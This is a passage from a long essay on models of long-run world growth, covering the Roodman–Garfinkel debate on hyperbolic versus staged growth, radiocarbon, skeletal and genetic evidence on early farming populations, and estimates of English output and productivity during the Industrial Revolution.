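Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel should have tested whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important test. He had started with a B of 1 and only partly revised the document. He proposed, as a minimum standard, that perfectly accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 shouldn't give an estimate of B significantly below 0.5. He added that his regressions treated chance more simply than Roodman's did, and that a better treatment might change the result.

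Roodman's second objection was that neither side can say a curve fits badly without first saying what kind of errors it allows. Anyone can write

population = curve + error

and choose any curve at all. Roodman's example was the Manhattan skyline. The error term absorbs whatever the curve misses, so the equation always holds exactly, and no data could count against it.

The equation becomes testable once it includes an assumption about its errors, usually that they average zero and are independent of one another. In the table above, the hyperbola is too low at four dates in a row, then too high at four, then too low at three. Independent errors would rarely fall into such long runs. This pattern is better evidence against the hyperbola than the size of any one error.

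Roodman thought Garfinkel had been unfair to Kremer, who did check whether his errors were independent. But the same standard counts against Roodman's own model, whose errors also come in runs. He accepted this and said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

### Paying for extra parameters

Christiano objected to the model with three exponential modes because it has many more parameters (adjustable numbers) than a single curve. A model with more parameters can match more possible histories, so it should fit the actual one better even if it is wrong. Each version of the model should also get a lower probability before seeing the data, because there are so many versions.

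Hanson fit hyperbolas and his own models to 54 data points. The best hyperbola was off by 10% on average and his own models by under 2%, but his models have eight parameters each, compared with two or three for a hyperbola.

The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing such models, gives each parameter a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of the number of data points, or about 4 points here. The penalty for five extra parameters is therefore about 20 points. If we treat Hanson's averages as typical errors, the improvement from 10% to 1.8% improves the score by about 185 points. By this rule, Hanson's model still leads by about 165 points after the penalty.

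However, the rule assumes 54 independent errors. Hanson found that the main errors left over from his fits were swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Only 8 to 24 such swings fit into the time since 10,000 BCE, so many neighbouring data points repeat much the same information, and eight parameters are a lot for so few independent movements.

The comparison is also biased against accelerating growth. Like von Foerster's group, Hanson fitted his hyperbola as a fixed function of time, and it reaches infinity in 2004, just after his data end. Roodman's model lets early shocks affect later growth, so the 10% error of Hanson's hyperbola is not evidence against that model.

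A fairer test would give both models random shocks and measurement errors and compare how probable the recorded figures are under each. Neither Christiano nor Garfinkel ran this test. Christiano expected Roodman's model to do better on China's population series, the only one he thought could be informative by itself.

They also disagreed about how much weight to give the farming era. Christiano thinks the time until growth speeds up depends on how fast the economy is already growing, so he measures time in doublings instead of years. In Roodman's series, GWP doubled about seven times in the 11,500 years before 1500 and about eight times in the five centuries since. By that measure, thousands of years without visible acceleration are fairly weak evidence against a single curve. They are much stronger evidence if accelerations are equally likely in any year.

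### Irregular growth under a ceiling

Christiano also argued that three constant growth rates fit the period after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel replied that this period can't settle the question. World growth could take many shapes during a transition between two kinds of economy, and there is no particular reason to expect it to look like a sum of exponentials. The figures for 1500 to 1800 are also partly guesswork, and the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes to other continents gave population an unusual boost.

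Garfinkel thinks a looser alternative is more likely than constant growth within each era. In this view, growth was irregular and each era had a rough upper limit on how fast it could go. Foragers who moved around could not build up much equipment, for example, while farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Below the limit, populations could surge, stagnate or collapse. Garfinkel cites McEvedy and Jones's estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, which works out at 0.35% a year, several times the average for the farming era.

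This fits the regional record better than smooth exponentials do, and it doesn't require the world economy to have followed a simple equation for ten thousand years. But almost any history is compatible with irregular growth under an unspecified limit, which is the weakness Roodman identified. Christiano similarly argued that if nobody can say what causes a revolution or how large it will be, the theory amounts to the claim that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon.

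Garfinkel replied that this degree of ignorance might be warranted. He leans towards a transition mainly because economic historians usually describe one and the sources of growth seem so different in each era. He considers the two views at least comparably plausible, which seems about right given the data.

### What depends on the choice

The dispute has less effect than one might expect on whether growth could accelerate again. Garfinkel himself says that if growth has jumped twice, a forecaster who knew only this should probably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate depends on the forecaster's starting assumptions and covers a jump at any time in the future. Roodman adds that Hanson's modes lead to something like a singularity anyway, because a mode that doubles output every few weeks could soon give way to an even faster one.

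Commentators who use the historical record in arguments about AI reached similar conclusions. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Garfinkel's work in the newsletter issue *How to make explanations of neurons compositional* (2020), thought both models were consistent with faster growth in future, though a single curve predicts it more strongly. Cold Takes says its case for an explosion in growth this century would still hold without the single curve, but would be somewhat weaker. A single curve is historical evidence for the feedback loop that AI might restore, while separate modes show only that growth has accelerated before.

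The choice of model matters much more for timing and abruptness. Suppose world growth starts at 3.1% a year and follows a single curve with Roodman's B of 0.55. It would reach 6% after about 28 years, 10% after 40 and 30% after 53. People would see growth rising for decades before it became extreme, and if it didn't rise, that would be evidence against the forecast.

If growth comes in separate modes, it could stay near 3% for decades or centuries and then change within a few years, as in Hanson's example of a jump from 6% to 500%. Steady growth today would then be poor evidence that no transition is coming. The recent slowdown has long run against the single-curve model's predictions, but it is a smaller problem for the separate-modes model, which predicts roughly constant growth until the next mode takes over.

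## Archaeological evidence on the shift to farming

Garfinkel's weighted estimates showed early acceleration mainly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, and the world population figures for those years are mostly guesses. Archaeologists have better evidence for particular places, which they can use to study how farming affected population growth.

Farming could have affected population growth in two ways. A field feeds more people than the same area of wild land, so growth might have sped up until the population reached a higher level, then slowed again. Or farming might have raised the growth rate for thousands of years, because farmers could keep improving their crops, animals and tools. Hanson assumes the second in his account of the farming mode.

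### Radiocarbon dates as a measure of population

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die. A laboratory can therefore estimate the age of charcoal, bone or seeds from the carbon-14 that remains. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert each result into a range of possible calendar dates, with a probability for each.

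To estimate population, archaeologists add up these probabilities for thousands of samples from a region. They assume that more people light more fires and leave more rubbish, so periods with more dates had more people. They usually also correct for the greater loss of older remains. The resulting curve shows relative changes in population, not numbers of people.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. The foraging population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Published radiocarbon studies gave similar rates for North America as a whole, Australia, and Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised long-run population growth, and that the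 global climate or human biology had probably set the rate everywhere.

At 0.04% a year, population doubles about every 1,700 years. That is nearly twice the 909 years that Hanson fitted for farming.

As a check, the study calculated growth from HYDE's world population figures and got 0.043%. HYDE doesn't use radiocarbon counts, but its early figures are largely guesswork, so this agreement adds little evidence.

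### What the radiocarbon curves miss

Anthropologists have recorded much faster growth among living foragers. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) lists rates of 0.26% a year for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa and 1.4% to 2% for four other groups. At 1% or more, 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so growth that fast can't have lasted.

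Tax records from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries suggest a different pattern, in which the Sámi population of northern Norway and Finland often grew by 1% to 3% a year and then crashed. One crash, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people at the time complained of hunger and scarce game.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such swings. They simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and built the usual summed curve. The curve showed almost none of the swings and followed only the long-run average population, which in the simulation depended on how much food the land produced.

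A radiocarbon growth rate of 0.04% a year mostly reflects how fast the number of people an area could support was rising. It is weak evidence about births and deaths in any one generation. Zahid and colleagues calculated that 4.11 births per woman would produce that growth rate, and that 4.15 would double it. Births seem unlikely to have stayed so finely balanced for thousands of years, but a food limit that repeatedly cut populations back would produce the same slow average.

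The method also counts occupied sites, which can understate population growth because farming settlements were usually bigger than foraging camps. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) used recorded societies and excavated settlements to estimate that a farming site held two to eight times as many people as a foraging site. The median ratio for recorded societies was 3.66. An extra 3.66-fold rise in population over 6,000 years would add about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. That would close more than half the gap between Europe's 0.04% and the 0.076% implied by Hanson's farming mode.

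Other problems affect the timing of changes. A summed curve reflects both the number of samples from a period and the uncertainty of their dates. Even if a hundred samples all came from the same year, their sum would spread over decades or centuries, making a sudden rise look gradual. The calibration curve can also create false spikes, and archaeologists don't sample all periods equally. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, set aside nine of 17 world regions, partly because they suspected bias. In Southern Asia, for example, their database had many dates from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and none before or after.

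Newer methods address some of this by estimating growth rates together with the uncertainty from sampling and calibration, but they can't correct for a biased choice of sites. A study of the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021), found that growth changed considerably about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming.

### Young skeletons in cemeteries

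Cemeteries provide evidence about births. A growing population has many children relative to adults, so a larger share of its dead are young. A high share of young skeletons is therefore mainly a sign of high fertility rather than unusually deadly conditions. Researchers usually divide the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 by the number aged 5 and over, leaving out younger children because their remains are often missing.

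The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used this index to compare about 200 cemeteries. According to the review *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020), he found a fairly abrupt rise in fertility after people took up farming. In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, estimated fertility rises from 4.5 to 10 births per woman. Zahid and colleagues cite a much smaller increase of two births from Bocquet-Appel's later work.

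*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* (2016) describes a two-stage explanation of how farming changed population growth. In the first stage, cereals and settled life let women have more children, and population grew by 1% to 2% a year. In the second, the death rate rose to match the birth rate because settled people lived among their own waste and caught new diseases, mothers breastfed for less time, and diets became less varied. Growth then stopped, with birth and death rates both higher than before farming.

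Downey and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules, which left 101 of the 212 cemeteries they had collected. Because farming reached different places at different times, they dated each cemetery relative to when farming arrived there. The median share of young skeletons was 16% before farming and 27% after it, and the share rose for about 720 years. The difference between the two periods was statistically significant, but there were too few skeletons to establish how fertility changed within the farming period.

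Cemeteries are good evidence that births increased, but they don't measure deaths well enough to give a growth rate. The figure of 1% to 2% a year can describe only short or local bursts. At 1% a year, a population would grow 65-fold in 420 years, but radiocarbon dates suggest that European farming populations roughly doubled over a boom of that length.

### Population histories from DNA

Geneticists can infer past population growth from the DNA of living people. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mothers to their children and gathers mutations at a roughly known rate, so geneticists can use the differences between two people's copies to estimate how long ago they shared an ancestor in the female line. In a small, stable population, many maternal lines die out by chance. More lines survive when a population grows, so many branches in today's family tree date from the start of growth.

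Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain used this method in 2011, first separating lineages associated with farmers from those associated with foragers. Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, reports that they sampled 425 people. Their western African farming sample began to grow sharply about 4,600 years ago, close to the archaeological date for farming there, though the growth could have begun anywhere from 3,000 to 10,000 years ago. The sample also shows growth starting about 38,000 years ago, long before farming.

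The abstract of Gignoux and colleagues' paper, which the genetics blogger Dienekes (2011) reproduces, reports population expansions in Europe, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa within the past 10,000 years. It says populations grew five times as fast with farming as during earlier forager expansions. Hanson's factor of 250 is far higher because his average for foragers includes every standstill and crash over two million years, while Gignoux and colleagues compared farmers with foragers who were already expanding.

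Other genetic studies disagree on whether population size changed when farming arrived. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, used ancient DNA to identify farmers' lineages among 1,151 living Europeans and found that those lineages expanded about 9,000 years ago. But Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, analysed more than 1,700 people from 20 populations and found no change in population size that coincided with the arrival of farming. Most of the changes they found were much older.

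The different ways of sorting people probably explain part of this. If farmers multiplied while foragers dwindled, farmers' lineages would show a strong expansion even if total population grew much less. Dienekes argues that farmers' maternal lines almost entirely replaced those of foragers in Europe. Similarly, Hawks doubted the European result because lineages common in Europe today may not have been there before farming. The genetic data are thus better evidence that farmers outgrew foragers than of how fast the whole population grew.

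### Booms and collapses in Europe

In 2013, Stephen Shennan and colleagues tested radiocarbon curves for 12 regions of western Europe against simulations of steady growth. In ten regions, population rose significantly above the long-run trend when farming arrived and later fell back. They found no good match between these swings and records of past climate.

Downey, Shennan and colleagues aligned 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions by when farming arrived in each. On average, population grew by 0.172% a year for 420 years, slightly more than doubling, and then shrank by 0.024% a year for 840 years, a total fall of about a fifth. In some regions, such as Britain, the decline approached the 30% to 60% lost in the Black Death. Disease, exhausted soil or dependence on a few crops could each explain such a collapse, but the dates alone don't show the cause.

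Later studies found similar swings elsewhere. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) used 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites. The curve starts rising about 8,100 years ago, peaks 600 years later and then declines for about a thousand years. Pollen provides a separate check, because forest grows back over abandoned fields. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports such regrowth between 2900 and 2500 BCE, alongside a population collapse. That collapse came more than two thousand years after farming reached the area, so it can't confirm the earlier decline that followed the arrival of farming.

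Not everyone accepts that a collapse usually followed the first boom. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019), which estimates population densities, found continuous growth in Central Europe and southern Scandinavia without a steep fall afterwards. In Southeast Europe, it dates the decline much later than Bocquet-Appel's model does.

### Whether the growth rates conflict

The table puts the main estimates side by side.

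| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's hunting mode | 0.0003% | 224,000 years |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado (Zahid and colleagues) | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| Hanson's farming mode | 0.076% | 909 years |
| European farmers during the first boom (Downey and colleagues) | 0.172% | 400 years |
| Recorded foragers (Tallavaara and Jørgensen) | 0.26% to 2% | 35 to 270 years |

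The fast European boom and the slow long-run average are compatible, because an average over thousands of years can hide a real burst of growth. Growth of 0.172% a year for 420 years followed by a decline of 0.024% a year for 840 gives an average of 0.041% a year, the same as in Wyoming and Colorado. The match is partly luck, and Zahid and colleagues' European rate comes from Shennan's study, so these aren't independent results.

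Another cause of the gap between 1,700 and 909 years is that Hanson's farming mode takes over around 5000 BCE, so it leaves out the slower growth before then. In Roodman's population series, growth between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE also averages 0.041% a year, but nearly all of it came after 5000 BCE, when the rate was 0.069% and population doubled about every 1,000 years.

The radiocarbon studies conflict with McEvedy and Jones's estimate that world population rose only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. If it had grown at 0.04% a year, as the studies suggest, it would have reached about 30 million, more than even the highest published estimates. The radiocarbon record therefore gives little support to the sharp worldwide acceleration around 5000 BCE that makes the change to farming look so abrupt in Hanson's fit.

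Forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year, more than 100 times as fast as Hanson's hunting mode, which challenges the idea that farming alone separates the slow era from the faster one. Such growth must have been fairly recent, since Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the world's population had grown at that rate for the 50,000 years before 1800, it would have started with only a few people.

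Foragers might not have kept up with farmers indefinitely, even though the two populations grew equally fast for several thousand years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that forager populations can grow in the long run only if the land becomes more productive. Warming after the ice age could have caused such population growth, but only for a time. Farmers could raise the number of people the land supported by clearing land and improving crops. In Wyoming and Colorado, the population curve levels off about 6,000 years ago and then declines. People may have moved away, though, and the curve for North America as a whole shows no such decline.

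Farming clearly raised population levels, often in bursts lasting a few centuries. The evidence that it also raised the long-run growth rate is much weaker. It comes mainly from world population totals, which show growth continuing long after the first booms, and from comparing growth after farming began with growth during the very long forager past.

### How gradual the change was

In the Middle East, where farming began earliest, the shift took thousands of years. Lima and colleagues find that population began to rise about 12,000 years ago, with the clearest break in the trend about 10,440 years ago. Growth came in eight waves and continued until about 8,000 years ago.

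Plants changed slowly too. Wild cereals drop their ripe grain, while domesticated ones hold it until harvest. People in the region cultivated cereals for a thousand years or more before domesticated forms had fully replaced the wild ones. For much of that time they also hunted and gathered, so the shift from foraging to farming has no single date.

Lima and colleagues also report that growth in all eight of their regions first sped up as population rose and later slowed, as it did in Western countries after the Industrial Revolution. They attribute this to feedback between population and technology. But they chose periods in which population rose from a low level to a high one, and growth has to speed up and then slow down in any such period. One of the regions is Australia, where people lived by foraging, so the pattern isn't specific to farming.

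### Why people began to farm

The economist Samuel Bowles argued in 2011 that the first farmers got no more food from an hour of growing cereals than foragers did from an hour of foraging. If he is right, farming didn't begin as an obviously better technology. Farming could still support more people because it produced more food from the same land, but that doesn't explain why anyone would choose it.

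Climate change helps explain why people began farming in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, after doing without it for so long. Since the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago, the climate has been warmer and more stable, with more carbon dioxide in the air for plants to use. These changes don't explain why some groups in suitable climates started much earlier than others. A related explanation is seasonality. Where wild food is plentiful in one season and scarce in another, people gain more from storing it. Stored grain ties them to one place, and settled people can more easily tend plants.

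Another explanation, in line with Boserup's theory, is that people took up farming because growing populations strained the supply of wild food. If so, population should have grown before farming began. Downey and colleagues say that evidence from European cemeteries helped refute this explanation because it shows no such growth. However, migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so evidence about European foragers can't show why people elsewhere invented it.

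Eastern North America is a better test, because people there domesticated local plants themselves. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) examined the region around seven sites with the earliest domesticated plants. According to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016), the researchers used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates and found that the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago. It kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before plants were domesticated around 5,000 years ago.

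That order is consistent with population pressure causing the shift to farming, but doesn't prove that it did. People may have tended wild plants for centuries before the plants changed enough for archaeologists to recognise them as domesticated, so early cultivation could have caused some of the population growth. The simulation model in *Human-Plant Coevolution* (2022) allows for effects in both directions. People make plants more useful, the plants support more people, and the larger population needs still more food.

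Property may also have mattered. Someone who plants a field has to wait months for the harvest, and has little reason to plant if others are likely to take the crop. Foragers who share whatever they find therefore have less reason to plant, so farming and private ownership may have had to develop together. This could explain why farming was slow to catch on, and it is compatible with explanations based on a better climate or population pressure. Radiocarbon dates can't test this idea because they don't show who owned the grain.

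Climate matters for Hanson's dating of the next growth mode. If farming could not begin until an ice age ended, the number of doublings under foraging depended on climate as well as on the forager economy, so it is weaker evidence of how long other modes should last.

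## Economic-history evidence on the Industrial Revolution

Historians know far more about the Industrial Revolution than about the shift to farming. It began in England, where enough accounts and tax records survive for historians to estimate output for every year since 1270. These estimates show how quickly growth sped up there and help test explanations of why it did.

### Rebuilding output sector by sector

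Nobody calculated national income in 1400, so Broadberry and his colleagues estimated it from the output of farming, industry and services, as Broadberry (2022) describes in *British Economic Growth and Development*. For farming, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, taking both figures from manor accounts up to 1492, inventories of farmers' estates from 1553 to 1720, and farm accounts after that. No similar source covers the years from 1492 to 1553, so they inferred farm output in that period from prices and wages.

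For industry, they used records such as cloth exports, duties on tin and the capacity of iron furnaces. For services, they used records such as shipping tonnage and tax revenue, and assumed that housing and domestic service grew at the same rate as the population. They then combined the three sectors into a weighted total and divided it by population. On this measure, output per person grew by 0.18% a year in England between the 1270s and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Great Britain between 1700 and 1870.

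Historians accepted low estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution only after a major revision in the 1980s. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley (1982) found that industry had grown about a third more slowly in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries than earlier estimates implied. Nicholas Crafts revised the estimates for the whole economy. According to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, he put growth in output per person at 0.31% a year between 1700 and 1760 and 0.35% between 1780 and 1801, so it barely changed as the first factories opened.

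The revision left estimates of output in the mid-nineteenth century almost unchanged, so slower growth meant that Britain had started out richer. If an economy reaches a level of 100 after a century of 1% growth, it started at 37. If it grew by only 0.5%, it started at 61, and the additional growth must have happened earlier. Later research partly reversed the revision by finding that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than the 1980s estimates assumed. Crafts therefore concluded in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* that output per industrial worker had grown faster than those estimates implied, though still more slowly than the pre-revision estimates implied.

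### Inferring productivity from wages and population

The economic historian Gregory Clark, who started from incomes instead of output, estimated that incomes during the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier (Crafts and Mills, 2017, *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*). Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues suggest in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* that people came to work more days a year, which would raise output per person even if daily pay stayed the same. They also doubt that the daily wages recorded for the late Middle Ages were typical.

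Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages in a different way, to estimate productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and equipment. The simplest version of their method uses one equation:

real wage = constant × productivity / population^α

The exponent α measures how steeply wages fall as more people share a fixed amount of land. The Black Death provides a way to estimate α because it cut the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. At this value, halving the population raises wages by 62% even if productivity doesn't change, and any further rise in wages must come from higher productivity.

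In the 1630s, England had almost the same population and the same real wages as in the first decade of the 1300s, so its productivity had hardly changed in three centuries. Wages and population then began to rise together, which could only happen if productivity was growing.

The full model adds capital and gives 1600 as the most likely starting date. Productivity growth was zero before then, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is uncertain, and the simple version of the model gives only a 59% probability that growth began before 1640.

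The estimated size of the later acceleration depends on how one treats land. Coal-powered steam engines let people produce energy without using much land, so Bouscasse and colleagues allow land to matter less in production after 1760. If they hold its importance constant, their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 rises from 5% to 16% per decade. Both estimates fit the same data on wages and population, but the higher one includes the gains from reduced dependence on land, which the lower one treats as a change in the structure of the economy.

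### Growth rates by period

The table combines Broadberry's growth rates with these productivity estimates, converted to annual rates. The first three columns of figures cover England until 1700, Great Britain from 1700 to 1870 and the United Kingdom after that. The productivity estimates cover only England.

| Period | Output | Population | Output per person | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
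| 1270s–1350s | −0.41% | −0.22% | −0.18% | 0% |
| 1350s–1400s | −0.30% | −1.06% | 0.76% | 0% |
| 1400s–1650s | 0.41% | 0.36% | 0.05% | 0% until 1600, then 0.2% |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.78% | −0.04% | 0.82% | 0.2% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.49% | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| 1750s–1800s | 1.21% | 0.77% | 0.44% | 0.2% |
| 1800s–1850s | 2.08% | 1.34% | 0.74% | 0.5% |
| 1850s–1870 | 2.12% | 1.54% | 0.58% | 0.5% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% | – |

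The first and third rows average Broadberry's figures for shorter periods. For output in the 1850s–1870, the table uses the sum of the other two rates, because the printed figure of 0.12% appears to be a misprint.

### Two slow steps

Crafts and Mills fitted a series of straight-line trends to the annual estimates of output per person. Trend growth was 0.03% a year until 1663, 0.84% until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that. The 95% confidence intervals for successive periods don't overlap, but Crafts and Mills chose the dates by eye and calculated the intervals as if those dates were known. When they let the trend vary smoothly instead, its standard error was about 0.8 percentage points, so large that none of the changes in growth was statistically significant at conventional levels. They also cite a study that allowed only two breaks and found them in 1582 and 1853.

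The evidence fits two slow steps better than one sudden change. Growth began in the seventeenth century and sped up again in the early nineteenth. It took about 220 years, from 1600 to the 1820s, for growth in output per person to settle at about 1% a year. Total output growth rose faster, from about 0.5% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 2.1% a century later, but population growth made up nearly two thirds of the later figure. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) likewise describes a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

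Workers also left farming gradually. Broadberry estimates that farming's share of the workforce fell from 58% in 1522 to 37% in 1759, before most of the Industrial Revolution's famous machines existed. Output per industrial worker then grew by about 0.6% a year until 1801 and about 1.2% a year over the next half-century.

The first step partly resembled earlier growth spurts, such as the one after the Black Death, when output per person rose because fewer people shared the land. In the late seventeenth century, population again fell slightly and people worked more days, though Broadberry attributes more than half of the growth to productivity. The gains also lasted. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, found that recessions tended to become milder after about 1670. Output per person rose partly because the economy shrank less often, not only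 because it grew faster in good years.

Someone living in 1700 could reasonably have expected the growth to fade. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. With population responding so weakly, modest productivity growth could keep wages high for centuries before a larger population brought them down again. Historians have identified several such golden ages, including in Song China and Holland, that did not lead to an industrial revolution.

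The size of the British acceleration depends on the baseline period. Output per person grew about 15 times as fast in the first half of the nineteenth century as between the 1400s and 1650s, which matches Clancy's factor. Compared with the first half of the eighteenth century, it grew only about four times as fast.

### Cheap coal and high wages

Explanations of the Industrial Revolution differ in whether they suggest that growth will accelerate again. If growing populations, markets and knowledge caused the Industrial Revolution, growth may accelerate again as economies get larger. If it required a rare combination of circumstances, past growth gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

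Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution mainly by Britain's rare combination of high wages and cheap coal. As Broadberry summarises the argument, London grew so much from the seventeenth century that firewood became expensive and shipping coal from Newcastle became worthwhile. Trade and the growth of towns also kept wages high. British manufacturers therefore had an unusually strong reason to use machines that saved labour and burned coal. In countries with cheaper labour and more expensive fuel, these machines became profitable only after engineers had improved them.

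Allen's theory explains why the steam engine and mechanical spinning were profitable in Britain first, but not why productivity started growing around 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore think it helps explain how growth continued and why it took the form it did. Their estimates are consistent with an important role for coal, because output came to depend less on land. They estimate that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution but by only 0.29% in 1860. However, they infer this decline from land rents, which rose only modestly while labour and capital grew quickly, rather than from measurements of coal use.

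The wage data are harder to interpret because historians disagree about how much real wages rose between 1770 and 1850 and how many days a year people worked. A family could earn more in a year by working more days, without labour becoming more expensive for employers. Allen's theory depends on how the cost of labour relative to fuel in England compared with that in other countries, so English real wages alone can't confirm it. In the series that Bouscasse and colleagues use, wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. This counts against the idea that rapidly rising wages set off mechanisation, but it doesn't refute Allen's theory, which requires wages to have been high but not to have been rising.

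A lucky supply of coal may also have made growth respond more strongly to the size of the economy, by reducing land's share of output. In the growth theory described earlier, the strength of this response, B, equals λ minus β times land's share. With λ and β both equal to 1, a fall in that share from 0.54 to 0.29 raises B from 0.46 to 0.71. This is a rough illustration, and it assumes that population keeps responding to output.

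### Useful knowledge and culture

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes the Industrial Revolution to an "Industrial Enlightenment". As *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (Naudé, 2026) describes it, people came to believe that science could improve everyday life. Better science led to better technology, which in turn gave scientists better instruments. Printing made useful knowledge easier to find. Britain also had many craftsmen with the skills to build what scientists and inventors designed, partly because of its earlier industries and its apprenticeship system.

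Broadberry's figures give this explanation some support. Between the 1690s and the 1830s, output per person grew by 0.34% a year, and productivity accounted for 0.31 percentage points of that. But he calculates productivity as the growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labour, education, capital and land, so a better legal system or an error in the data could raise it just as a new idea could.

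The timing is also hard to test because a culture of progress has no clear starting date, although the spread of printing across Europe after 1450 and the rise in literacy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fit growth starting around 1600. Mokyr's explanation combines accumulated knowledge, which grows with the number of people contributing to it, with British skills that other countries may have lacked. His explanation is compatible with Allen's, since prices can influence which machines people want while knowledge determines which ones they can build.

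### Institutions, trade and colonies

The timing of productivity growth fits poorly with Douglass North and Barry Weingast's theory that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 encouraged investment. They proposed that the revolution made property more secure by giving Parliament more power over the Crown. In the simple version of their method, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 4.2% per decade between 1640 and 1680 and by 4.5% per decade between 1680 and 1810, so there was no obvious jump after 1688.

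Other institutional changes came early enough. Serfdom collapsed after the Black Death, farmers gradually gained firmer rights to their land, and Henry VIII seized and sold the monasteries' land. But institutions changed throughout these centuries, so historians can find a suitable change before almost any acceleration. Institutions may instead explain why growth lasted. Broadberry suggests that a society recovers better from shocks when more people can look after their own economic interests, which would fit the milder recessions.

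Trade fits the early date better. The East India Company received its charter in 1600, exports of woollen cloth grew rapidly, and London's population rose from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them in the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Naudé also criticises Mokyr for giving too little weight to the "Great Expropriation", the seizure of land and other resources that some writers think made industrialisation possible.

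Colonies alone can't explain the Industrial Revolution, because Spain had a large American empire and was still much poorer than Britain by the mid-nineteenth century. A successful trading economy isn't enough either, since the Dutch had one before Britain did. Trade could have mattered a great deal in combination with coal or skilled craftsmen, but the fact that its timing fits doesn't show how much growth it caused. The trade explanation involves both scale, because trade enlarges markets and spreads ideas, and the particular routes and territories Britain came to control.

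### Population scale

Britain's own population was too small to explain why it industrialised first. The scale theory is more plausible when applied to everyone whose ideas could reach Britain, which is how Kremer applied it.

English data can't rule out Kremer's theory for the period before 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that, under his theory, the world population growth he used for 1200 to 1500 implies productivity growth of 0.4% per decade. They estimate that productivity growth in England was zero, but their uncertainty range includes 0.4%.

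The theory fits the evidence less well after 1600. World population roughly doubled between 1500 and 1800. If progress is proportional to population, productivity growth should have risen to about 0.8% per decade, slightly below the estimated range of 1% to 4% for England. The gap was wider in 1810–1860, when the estimated range for England was 3% to 8%. This doesn't refute a theory about the whole world, because England was the leading economy, not a typical one. But it suggests that population size alone can't explain how much faster England grew, or why the faster growth happened there.

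### A series of hard steps

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, treats the Industrial Revolution as the result of several unlikely steps. He borrows a model that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's history. If k steps must all happen, and each would normally take much longer than the time available, the probability that all of them have happened by time t is roughly proportional to t^k. With six steps, doubling the time available makes it about 64 times as likely that all of them happen, so if they do, the last one usually happens late in that period.

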